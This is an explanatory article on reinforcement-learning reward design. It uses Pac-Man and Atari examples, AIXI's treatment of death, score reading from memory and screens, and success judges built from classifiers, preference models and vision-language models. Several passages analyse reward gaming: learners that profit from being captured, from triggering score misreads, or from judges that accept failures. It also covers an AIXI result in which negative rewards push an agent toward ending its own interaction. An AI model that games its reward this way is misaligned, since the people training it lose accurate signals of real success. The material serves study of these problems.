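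Small penalties can also shift the break-even point. One published reward function that Knox lists, for crossing an intersection with a blocked view, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. If waiting carried no penalty, the car should cross whenever the risk of a collision is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. But if the alternative is to wait 100 steps, which loses a full point, the limit doubles to about 18 percent. A designer who adds the step penalty just to stop the car from dawdling might not notice that it also makes the car accept a higher risk of collision.

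One way to avoid assigning values to these trade-offs is to reward only the final result. If Pac-Man gets 1 for winning and no other reward, as in a question DTU sets its students, the average reward is the probability of winning. The learner should then take any risk that makes a win more likely and no others. This reward is easy to understand, but a learner that starts with no knowledge gets no guidance from it until its first win.

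### When capture brings a new maze

The 18 percent limit leaves out what happens after capture, which can matter more than the penalty. In Veness and colleagues' game, the learner gets a new maze full of food after each episode, whether it was captured or cleared the maze.

Suppose the last pellet is 40 steps away and the learner can earn an average of 2 per step in a fresh maze, somewhat more than the 1 to 1.5 that the actual agent reached. Without a bonus for clearing the maze, finishing it earns 10 − 40 = −30. If the learner instead runs straight into a nearby ghost, it loses 50 but then has about 40 steps in a new maze, which brings its total to about −50 + 80 = +30. In both cases it has a fresh maze after 40 steps, so there is no further difference to count, and the learner earns more by getting caught.

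With the bonus of 100, finishing earns +70 and is clearly the better option. The bonus rewards success and also stops the learner from using the ghosts to force a reset.

The calculation works for other numbers too. If the last pellet is $d$ steps away, a fresh maze earns $g$ per step and the bonus is $B$, finishing is better when

$$B + 60 > (g+1)\,d.$$

Without a bonus, a learner with $g = 2$ should finish only if the pellet is less than 20 steps away. A bonus of 100 raises the limit to 53 steps. A better player needs a larger bonus, because it has more to gain from a new maze. If it could earn 4 per step, the limit would fall to 32 steps, and with the pellet 40 steps away it would again do better to get caught. So rewards that work for a mediocre learner can fail once the learner improves.

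Veness and colleagues' agent probably would not have found this trick, because it looks only four steps ahead. Eating three pellets and being captured in the new maze would earn it about −24, compared with −4 for wandering around. A designer who extended the look-ahead to improve the agent's play would also remove its protection against the trick.

### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, because it multiplies every return by that number. If a pellet earned 1, a move −0.1 and capture −5, the break-even risk would still be 18 percent. Abel and Ho make the related point that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, because only the preferences that the rewards produce matter. But the scaling has to apply equally to every reward. Clipping large rewards to a maximum, for example, changes the ratios between rewards.

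Adding a constant to every reward is more dangerous because longer plans receive the constant more times. Knox writes that for this to be safe, all possible futures from a given state must have the same length. The Pac-Man agent's plans all have four steps, so adding a constant to its rewards was harmless.

Suppose instead that the learner has two actions and at most 100 steps. "Exit" ends the episode, and "loop" keeps it going.

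| | Exit at once | Loop for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step earns −1 | −1 | −100 |
| After adding 2 to every reward | +1 | +100 |

With the original rewards, the learner should leave immediately. Changing −1 to +1 reverses the task, so the learner should now stay as long as possible. If the episode always lasted 100 steps, with the learner receiving 0 for each step after it exits, the same change of +2 would also raise those zeros to 2. Exiting on the first step would then earn 199 and looping would earn 100, which is still a difference of 99.

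When the learner can end the episode, a negative reward per step encourages it to finish quickly and a positive one encourages it to linger. Hurrying can also be a problem. Suppose a capture in DTU's game ended the episode but lost only 5 points, and there was no bonus for winning. With the last pellet 40 steps away and 1 point lost per step, running into a ghost would earn about −5 and finishing would earn −30. Unlike in the resetting maze, the learner could earn nothing after capture, but it would avoid the remaining step penalties.

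Adding a constant to the utility of every complete history is harmless, but under the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the rewards themselves can only be multiplied, all by the same positive number.

### Death in universal AI

The same problem appears less obviously in AIXI. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the end of the interaction, after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. Capture in the resetting Pac-Man is not death in this sense.

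Some of AIXI's candidate environments are programs that produce output for a while and then stop. No algorithm can remove them all, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will keep producing output. As a result, the probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next observations and rewards can add up to less than 1. Such a set of probabilities is called a semimeasure. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step.

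Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises expected return, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. This value doesn't have to be chosen, because steps that never happen add nothing to the return. Whether death is good or bad for the agent therefore depends on the other rewards. If they range from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than death, and if they range from −1 to 0, nothing is better. They also prove that, when rewards are non-negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

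Shifting every reward by the same amount can change the agent's choice even if none of the rewards is negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1. The perilous one gives a reward of 2, but half of the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the perilous one has a value of 2/3. If we subtract 1 from each reward, the safe action gives 0 and the perilous one gives 1. The values become 0 and 1/3, so the agent should choose the perilous action.

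Veness and colleagues' offset would matter for the same reason if the agent were AIXI itself. Without it, a long run of ordinary moves at −1 each would be worse than death. With an offset of 60, each of those moves would earn 59, and death would be as bad as earning the lowest possible reward forever. Their approximation of AIXI avoids this problem because its probabilities always add up to 1.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can come to underestimate its risk of death. Suppose it considers two environments that are identical except that one carries a 10 percent risk of death at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9, so after 20 steps the relative weight is 12 percent of its original value. The agent never gets evidence in the other direction, because it can't observe its own death. Martin and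 colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it actually takes, approaches zero even if the true risk remains high. But it may still believe that other actions are deadly. If it always stays away from a cliff, its survival isn't evidence about what would happen if it jumped.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism. An agent with such rewards would have a reason to shut itself down once it became capable enough, and the designer wouldn't have to specify in advance what counts as too capable. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, since it might do a lot of damage while trying to end the interaction. The learning result raises another problem, because an agent that has survived many risks may come to expect that the same actions will never kill it.

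Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually matches a real risk of death. They suggest that it could instead represent the agent's ignorance when some of its hypotheses have stopped making predictions. The agent could handle this by assuming the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the values are the same as before. In the perilous environment, however, the lowest reward is 1. Assuming a reward of 1 per step after an ending raises the value of the perilous action from 2/3 to 4/3, which is more than the safe action's value of 1.

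On this reading, adding a constant to all the rewards is harmless again, because the worst case shifts along with everything else. When rewards are negative, the agent also no longer has a reason to seek death. But Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism, and the perilous example shows that assuming the worst doesn't always make an agent cautious. If the designer cares about endings, including an explicit final state with its own reward is safer than relying on the 0 that comes from the mathematics.

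### How the discount factor changes the prices

A discount factor changes the relative size of rewards without changing the table. A bonus of 100 that is 40 steps away is worth about 67 now with $\gamma = 0.99$, 13 with 0.95 and only 1.5 with 0.9. Here is the effect on the maze with one pellet left, again assuming a reward of 2 per step in a fresh maze.

| Discount factor | Value now of 100 points in 40 steps | Finish, no bonus | Get caught at once | Finish, with bonus |
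|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100 | −30 | +30 | +70 |
| 0.99 | 67 | −26 | +16 | +40 |
| 0.95 | 13 | −16 | −15 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | −10 | −30 | −8 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, getting caught is no longer attractive even without the bonus, because the penalty comes immediately and most of the benefit comes later. But the bonus also has nearly no effect. Wandering for 40 steps is worth about −10, and walking to the last pellet is only about 2 points better. A learner with slightly inaccurate estimates may never distinguish the two.

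Discounting can make the learner reckless too. Suppose it can eat a pellet worth 9 now by entering a dead end where a ghost is certain to catch it 20 steps later, and suppose we ignore any rewards in between. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the capture counts as −41 and the learner should stay out. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts as only −6 and the learner should go in. A penalty of 500 would then count as −61 and keep it out, so the designer can't choose the penalty without knowing the discount factor.

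Knox calculates that in a driving task with ten steps per second, a reward falls to a tenth of its value in about 2 seconds with a discount factor of 0.9, 23 seconds with 0.99, and 4 minutes with 0.999. Rewards a minute away therefore have little influence on how a car trained with 0.99 drives.

Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of a task that has a natural end, partly because people don't discount when they judge outcomes and partly because an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. The learning algorithm can still use its own discount factor, usually 0.99 or less, to keep training stable. In the Pac-Man example, the designer would count the bonus as the full 100 when comparing finished policies, even if discounting had reduced it to 67 during training.

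## Reading a reward from a game's memory or screen

A designer who is happy with the point values that a game's programmers chose can use the score as the reward, but the score still has to reach the learner at every step. If the designer wrote the game, the program can send the score, as in the 16-bit Pac-Man. With someone else's game, the designer has to find the score in the memory of the machine that runs the game or on the screen.

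### From memory

The Arcade Learning Environment runs the original Atari programs in an emulator, software that imitates the console, so other code on the same computer can read the 128 bytes of memory where a game keeps its score. Bellemare and colleagues wrote separate code for each game to work out the score and whether the game has ended. This code relies on knowledge of the particular game, which the learner isn't given. The reward is usually the change in score since the previous frame.

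Gym Retro, a later platform from OpenAI, stores this knowledge in small data files. For the Sega game Airstriker, OpenAI's *Game Integration* guide lists the score at memory address 16712270, as a four-byte integer with the most significant byte first. The lives and a game-over flag have their own addresses, and the episode ends when the flag is 1 and the lives are 0. By May 2018 the platform covered more than 1,000 games, according to OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018).

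To find the right address, the designer plays the game and searches for values that change along with the score. The same byte can also stand for different numbers, depending on how it is read. Farama Foundation's *Game Integration*, the guide to a current version called Stable Retro, gives the example of a byte with the hexadecimal value 81, which means 129 as an unsigned number, −127 as a signed one, 81 if each half of the byte holds a decimal digit, and 1 if only the lower half does.

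### From the screen

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) let agents use a remote desktop through its screen, keyboard and mouse, so almost any program could become an environment without access to its code. The first release included 1,000 Flash browser games. OpenAI could not read their scores from memory because each game stored its score differently, but many games showed it on screen.

OpenAI found that ready-made programs for reading text in images, such as Tesseract, did very well with standard fonts on a clean background but struggled with games. Every game has its own lettering, the background may move behind the digits, and flashing animations or passing objects can cover them. OpenAI therefore trained a neural network to read scores. It ran alongside the game, read the score from its own copy of the screen, and sent it to the agent over a separate connection from the picture. Only 100 of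 the 1,000 Flash games had a reward function at release.

The games also ran in real time, whether or not the agent was ready. Over the public internet, a picture took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, the agent took 10 to choose an action, and the action took 30 to have an effect. The total delay was nine frames at 60 frames a second. As the documentation in OpenAI's *universe* explains, the software on the agent's side also queued the rewards. A reward could therefore reach the agent several actions after the one that earned it.

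Delay alone did not prevent learning. One agent trained for an hour on Pong at four times the normal speed and reached a score of +17 out of 21, while humans scored −11. But Pong was one of the Atari games, whose scores OpenAI could read from memory, so this result doesn't measure how well the score reader worked.

When OpenAI released a first version of Gym Retro, it wrote in *Retro Contest* (2018) that it had not been able to get good results from Universe because the environments did not wait for the agent, they could run only in real time, and detecting a game's state from the screen was often unreliable. OpenAI did not separate the effects of these problems, but the real-time limit was serious in itself. The Atari emulator can produce up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the normal speed, so a learner can get through four days of play in an hour. Gym Retro went back to using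 emulators and reading memory addresses.

Reading the score more accurately would not have helped with the boat-racing agent described earlier, which OpenAI trained in Universe, because the score itself was a poor measure of the task.

### Physical Atari

Keen Technologies, a company founded by the programmer John Carmack, ran into the same difficulty with a robot that plays Atari games using a camera and a joystick. Carmack presented the project at the 2025 Upper Bound conference (Amii, *Keen Technologies Research Directions*, 2025). One slide describes score and life detection as "surprisingly, the trickiest part!" and raises the question of whether this hasn't been solved since MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. It also mentions asking a language model for the score and notes that the problem depends on the game. The next slide introduces a custom box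 that displays the score as machine-readable tags.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small computer inside a box runs the Arcade Learning Environment and shows the game on a five-inch screen. A camera films the screen and sends the pictures to a desktop computer, which runs the learner. The learner's actions go to a robot with three motors, which moves an ordinary Atari joystick connected to the box. The system can be built for less than $1,000.

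Since the box runs the emulator, it already has the reward and only needs to get it through the camera. It does this with AprilTags, square patterns that each stand for an ID number and that software can easily recognise in a picture. The scheme works as follows:

1. Tags 0 to 3 mark the corners of the screen. From their positions, a program calculates how the camera's angle distorts the picture, corrects it and cuts out the game. The camera therefore doesn't need to be in an exact position.
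2. A tag at the top right gives the value of the reward. Tag 10 means 0, tag 11 means +1 and tag 12 means −1.
3. A tag at the bottom right changes every time there is a non-zero reward, going from 15 to 16 to 17 and back to 15. If the reward is zero, it stays the same.
4. A program on the learner's computer decodes the tags and gives the learner the corrected picture and the reward.

Here is what the two reward tags would show if Pac-Man ate dots on two successive frames.

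| Frame | Event | Value tag | Change tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | Eats a dot | 11 | 16 |
| 3 | Eats a dot | 11 | 17 |
| 4 | Nothing | 10 | 17 |

With only the value tag, two pictures in a row with tag 11 could mean two dots, or one dot that the camera captured twice. The change tag distinguishes these cases. The game runs at 60 frames a second and the camera at 30, so two rewards can occur between pictures. If the cycle had only two tags, the second reward would bring back the original tag, and it would look as if there had been no reward. With three, a jump from 15 to 17 shows that there were two rewards. Three rewards between pictures would still go undetected, but that should happen only if the system misses a picture.

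The decoding program is the same for every game and does not learn. The learner never has to discover what a tag means, and its training can't make the decoder worse.

To measure the system's response time, Javed and colleagues displayed a tag that called for a particular joystick position and timed how long the joystick took to reach it. The delay was about 165 milliseconds, not including the time a neural network would need to choose an action. This is about five steps at 30 steps a second, so the reward for a move arrives at least that much later. The learner's training targets add up the rewards over 12 steps, or 0.4 seconds, which is long enough to include a move and its first effects. The learner also receives a summary of its recent actions.

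Javed and colleagues trained this learner on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each game had at least four runs of five and a half hours each. The learner improved in all six games. The experiments took about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. In a second experiment, trained policies did worse in every game when they controlled a different robot of the same design. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

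The reward tags work reliably, but they don't solve the problem of reading a score. The box has the score only because it runs an emulator with access to the game's memory. A robot in front of an unmodified console would need a score reader like the one in Universe, or a model that can judge images. The tags are also limited to three values, so eating a dot and eating a ghost both give +1.

### Clipping the reward

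Many Atari learners impose this limit on purpose. In *Pong*, a point is worth 1. The manual for *Ms. Pac-Man* on the Atari 2600 lists 10 points for a dot, 50 for an energy pill, and 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 for the first to fourth ghosts. Larger rewards lead to larger errors in training, and so to larger changes to the network. A step size that works for *Pong* may be far too big for *Ms. Pac-Man*.

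The usual solution, introduced by DQN, the 2015 version of the Atari network by Mnih and colleagues, is to clip rewards, treating anything above 1 as 1 and anything below −1 as −1. Since Atari scores are whole numbers, clipping leaves only the sign of each reward. Bellemare and colleagues had instead divided every reward by the first non-zero reward in the game, as Machado and colleagues explain. That preserves the ratios between rewards but works well only if that first reward is typical.

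Clipping changes what the learner should do. Eating an energy pill and then all four ghosts earns 3,050 points, as much as 305 dots, but after clipping it earns only 5, as much as five dots. If the chase takes as long as eating ten dots, a learner maximizing clipped rewards should eat the dots and ignore the ghosts, even though it would score 100 points instead of 3,050.

The effect on the 16-bit Pac-Man would be worse. Moving onto an empty square would still give −1, getting caught would also give −1, and moving safely onto a pellet would give +1. If the risk of capture is $p$, the expected immediate reward for going after a pellet is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, which is better than the −1 for an empty square whenever the risk is below 100 percent. With the original rewards, the risk had to be below 20 percent.

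### Removing the clipping

Pop-Art is a way to train on the true rewards without having to choose a new step size for each game. It comes from van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Instead of changing the rewards, it rescales the training targets, which are the estimates of return that the network learns to match. It keeps a running average $\mu$ of the targets and a measure $\sigma$ of how widely they vary, and trains the network to output

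$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

in place of the target $Y$. Multiplying the output by $\sigma$ and adding $\mu$ gives the estimate of return in the game's own points, so a ghost remains worth far more than a dot.

There is a complication. When the learner eats its first ghost, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, and this would alter every estimate the network has already learned. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ of the network's last layer at the same time:

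$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose $\mu$ stays at 0 and $\sigma$ goes from 10 to 100. An output of 3, which represented a return of 30, becomes 0.3 after the adjustment and still represents 30.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared a clipped version of DQN with a Pop-Art version on 57 games. Without either method, the typical size of a training update varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping reduced that factor to just under 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100.

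In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not pursue ghosts any more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to chase ghosts and got higher scores. But in Time Pilot, the true rewards led to lower scores. The Pop-Art agent learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents give little weight to distant rewards.

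Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. Measured relative to human play, its median advantage in score was 0.4 percent, but the mean was 34 percent because scores in some games rose dramatically. Judging by these results, clipping barely lowers the score in a typical Atari game, though it can change how the agent plays.

Later work found similar results. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. Its median score was 110 percent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 percent with the true ones. Without Pop-Art, the same kind of agent reached about 60 percent with clipped rewards and close to 0 with the true ones. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping gave a much higher mean score than the alternatives it tested, but a designer can't count on that outside Atari. The paper suggests that collecting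 many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

*Observe and Look Further* (2018) found that Pop-Art did significantly worse than a method that compresses the estimates of return, shrinking large values much more than small ones. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression then became the main way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, including in Agent57, the best Atari agent at the time.

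### Ending the episode when a life is lost

The designer also has to tell the learner when an episode ends. In many Atari games the player has several lives, and losing one doesn't reduce the score. Suppose the learner estimates a return of 20 from its current position and then walks into a ghost. If the episode continues with the next life, from which the estimated return is about 19, the training target for the fatal move is $0 + 0.99 \times 19 \approx 19$, so the move looks almost as good as a safe one. The loss in score comes only when the lives run out, which may be too far in the future to affect the learner's estimates.

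During training, DQN ended the episode whenever the agent lost a life, so that losing a life would affect what the agent learned. The target for the fatal move was then 0. In tests, the agent played whole games.

However, this treats every life as the last one. Suppose the learner can grab a banana, worth 5,000 points in Ms. Pac-Man, but will certainly die right afterwards. The rest of the game is worth 6,000 points if it skips the banana and 5,500 if it takes the banana and continues with one life fewer. Taking the banana is better, with a total of 10,500 points against 6,000. But if the episode ends when a life is lost, the learner counts only the 5,000 points and skips the banana. In a game where most rewards are negative, ending the episode at each death could even make dying attractive, for the reasons given in the previous section.

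Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They cite later work by Bellemare and others, which found that ending episodes when a life is lost can make an agent perform worse. They also want to give learners as little game-specific information as possible, and the number of lives is game-specific. The current software still supplies that number. The Farama Foundation warns that some games resume after a lost life only when the agent presses a button, so an agent that hasn't learned this could wait forever.

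The end of a game can also cause problems. In Tennis, an agent can avoid losing points by never serving, so the game never ends. Bellemare and colleagues' software can therefore stop an episode after a fixed number of frames. Farama's guide to adding games recommends using a simple, reliable signal for the end of a game, even if it is slightly wrong. For example, ending the game with one life left is better than using a game-over signal that sometimes appears between levels.

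### Faults to look for

Most faults in reading memory produce rewards that look fine at first. The following are based on Farama's guide, with Pac-Man as the example.

| Fault | What the learner receives | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The code reads too few digits | When a dot takes the score from 9,990 to 10,000, a four-digit reading falls to 0 and the reward is −9,990 | Set the score to 9,999 in memory, then score again |
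| The code reads too many bytes | A huge reward when the game starts using the next byte, perhaps several levels later | Play through several levels |
| The game stores the score without its last zero | 1 for a dot instead of 10 | Compare the total reward with the score on the screen |
| The address holds the high score | Nothing until the learner beats the record | Change the value and see whether the current score changes |

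Some games also update the digits of the score on different frames. If the score goes from 190 to 200 and the tens digit changes first, the readings are 190, 100 and 200, and the rewards are −90 and +100. These add up to the correct 10, but clipping changes them to −1 and +1, so the agent gets no net reward for the dot. Farama's guide suggests rewarding only increases in the highest score so far, which in this example gives rewards of 0 and then 10.

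Misread digits have a similar effect. Suppose a score reader reads 1,230 as 7,230 because an explosion covers part of the first digit, and reads it correctly one step later. The rewards are +6,000 and −6,000. Without discounting they cancel out, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ they add up to $6{,}000 - 5{,}940 = 60$, as much as six dots, so a learner that can cause such explosions is rewarded for doing so. If the error lasts for 40 steps, the gain is almost 2,000.

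Missed events matter less if the reward is the change in a running total. If the reader fails for a moment while Pac-Man eats three dots, the next correct reading gives all 30 points at once. With clipping, however, the learner gets 1 for the three dots instead of 3. Physical Atari sends separate events and no running total, so a reward that the camera misses completely is lost. Code that adds a reward for every picture showing tag 11, without checking the change tag, may count a dot twice.

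Late rewards are harder to notice. A constant delay of a few steps mostly slows learning, but if the delay varies, the learner may credit a different action each time. Comparing the total reward with the score on the screen won't reveal the delay, because every point still arrives eventually. The designer has to check a recording frame by frame to confirm that each reward appears when the dot disappears.

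## Letting a model judge success from images

Most tasks don't come with a score, but the designer can use a model to judge success from images and supply the reward. For example, when a robot has to put a book on a shelf, nothing in the computer's memory records whether it did. A program that recognises a shelved book in a camera image would need much of the vision system that the robot is meant to learn. A person can tell at a glance, but the robot may need tens of thousands of steps of practice, which is too many to label by hand.

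### Classifiers trained on pictures of success

A success classifier is a network that takes an image and outputs the probability $p$ that the image shows the finished task. The designer collects pictures of success, trains the network to tell them apart from other pictures, and usually gives the learner a reward of $\log p$. This is 0 if $p$ is 100 percent, −0.7 if $p$ is 50 percent and −4.6 if $p$ is 1 percent. Since $p$ often rises gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal, the reward also gives the robot some guidance before it succeeds.

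Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tried this on a real robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book into a gap on a shelf. They provided 80 pictures of success for each task. Those for the book task showed the book in different gaps, so the classifier could learn that any gap would do, which a single picture of the goal could not show. But when they trained the classifier only once, before the robot started practising, the robot failed every trial of every task.

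The classifier had learned to separate the pictures of success from a limited set of failures. Its output for any other kind of picture was little better than a guess, and the robot found positions where that output was too high. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) introduced VICE, a method that keeps adding the learner's recent states to the examples of failure and retraining the classifier. A position wrongly classified as a success then soon stops earning a reward. In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. It ended an average of 2.7 metres from the target with a fixed classifier and 0.6 metres with VICE.

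VICE also labels the learner's real successes as failures, so it needs plenty of correct examples to balance these errors. Singh and colleagues got these examples by asking a person. At regular intervals, their system picked the recent picture it rated most likely to show success and asked the person whether it did. They chose these pictures because the robot was trying to reach the states they showed, and because only pictures that the classifier accepts can be false positives (failures mistaken for successes). The table shows the success rates over ten trials.

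| Training of the classifier | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before practice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the robot's own states as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| With a person's answers | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full method took 25 to 75 answers and one to four hours of practice per task. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, offers both fixed classifiers and VICE.

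### Reward models trained on comparisons

A backflip is a movement, so no single picture shows that a robot has done one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips and asked which they preferred. From the answers they trained a reward model, a network that estimates how good an outcome is and supplies the reward. Three processes run at the same time:

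1. The learner practises, using the reward model's current estimates as its rewards.
2. A program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the learner's recent behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

The reward model gives an estimated reward $\hat r$ for each step. To connect these estimates to the answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

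$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Suppose Pac-Man eats dots in one clip and bumps into walls in the other, and the estimated rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second. The formula gives an 82 percent chance that a person will prefer the first clip. If the person does, training moves the two totals further apart; otherwise, it moves them closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the 82 percent to 79 and limits the influence of a single mistaken answer.

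Only the difference between the totals matters. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally, so the answers can't determine which reward level should count as zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to average zero. The choice of zero matters if the learner can end an episode early, as in the earlier example with "exit" and "loop".

People needed three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

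The method also worked for behaviour that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the resulting backflips were less elegant. In the racing game Enduro, another learner was trained to drive alongside other cars, although the game awards points for passing them.

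### Scoring a picture against a written goal

Both of these methods need new examples or answers for every task. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, can avoid this because the designer only has to write down the goal. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used CLIP models, which learn from large collections of captioned images, without further training on the tasks.

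A CLIP model has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a direction in space. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match. This number means little on its own, so Baumli and colleagues compared the goal with a set of alternative descriptions. If $f(o)$ is the embedding of the image and $g(l)$ is that of the goal, the estimated probability that the image shows the goal is

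$$p = \frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'} \exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)},$$

where the sum covers the goal and all the alternatives. The smaller the temperature $\tau$, the more a small difference in similarity counts. The reward is 1 if $p$ is above a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when the learner gets a 1.

Suppose the goal is to open the calculator on a phone, and the alternatives are the clock and the calendar. The image has a similarity of 0.30 to the calculator description, 0.25 to the clock and 0.20 to the calendar. With a temperature of 0.02, $p$ is 92 percent, which earns a reward if the threshold is 90 percent. If the similarity to the clock were 0.29, $p$ would be only 62 percent and the reward would be 0. Because the result depends on the alternatives, Baumli and colleagues kept them fixed throughout training so that the same image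 would always get the same reward.

They tested the method on finding, lifting and moving objects in a simulated house and on opening apps on an Android phone. Agents that trained only on these rewards also improved on the true task. Among models ranging from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the larger ones judged success more accurately, and agents trained with them performed better. The prompt "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because captions usually describe what a picture shows.

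The agents' rewards were somewhat higher than their true performance justified, but Baumli and colleagues never saw true performance fall while the reward kept rising, at least within their training budget.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Recent judges are mostly large general models, some with extra training. They process a whole video or a series of screenshots and can take into account what happened before the final image.

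In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models watch 2,831 robot videos and rate each result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). GPT-5's ratings were off by an average of 0.81 points. The most accurate model, off by an average of 0.67, was a much smaller one they had trained for this purpose. Since most robot videos show successes, they created examples of failure by pairing videos with the wrong instructions or cutting off the ending.

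They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from three sources. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The Gemini model's average error on the videos was 0.91, so a gap of about a quarter of a point went along with a large difference in what the robot learned.

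Newer models judge success well on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Chen's model reached 95 percent on a type of robot from its training data, and GPT-6 Astra reached 93 percent with fewer images. On robots and labs outside its training data, Chen's model fell to 78 percent, slightly below the model it was built from. A human labeller also found 65 of 200 videos from the public too ambiguous to judge.

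In games, the SIMA 2 agent trains partly on ratings from Gemini. Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's instructions until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts. In ASKA, a game new to the agent, it initially succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

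Gemini provided both the rewards and these final scores, so a higher score could reflect either better play or play that Gemini overrates. A second experiment gives more independent evidence. An agent trained in a similar way, following instructions from people, got much further in the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human labels on two sets of web tasks. The WebVoyager judge accepted 45 percent of failures on the first set and 60 percent on the second, and WebJudge accepted 22 and 40 percent. The paper's own Universal Verifier accepted only 1 and 8 percent, but it rejected almost a third of successes. On the second set, it agreed with human labelers about as often as they agreed with one another.

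The Universal Verifier first writes a list of requirements without seeing the attempt. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and gives them more weight than the agent's own claims. This design seems to matter more than the underlying model. Rosset and colleagues tested the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2, the model behind their verifier. On the first set, the judge then accepted only 10 percent of failures but rejected 44 percent of successes, up from 24 percent.

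### How many rewards the learner deserves

Early in training, nearly every attempt fails, so a judge that accepts even a few percent of failures can reward more failures than successes. Suppose 2 percent of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and the judge accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 failures. Only 18 of the learner's 67 rewards, or about 27 percent, are for successful attempts.

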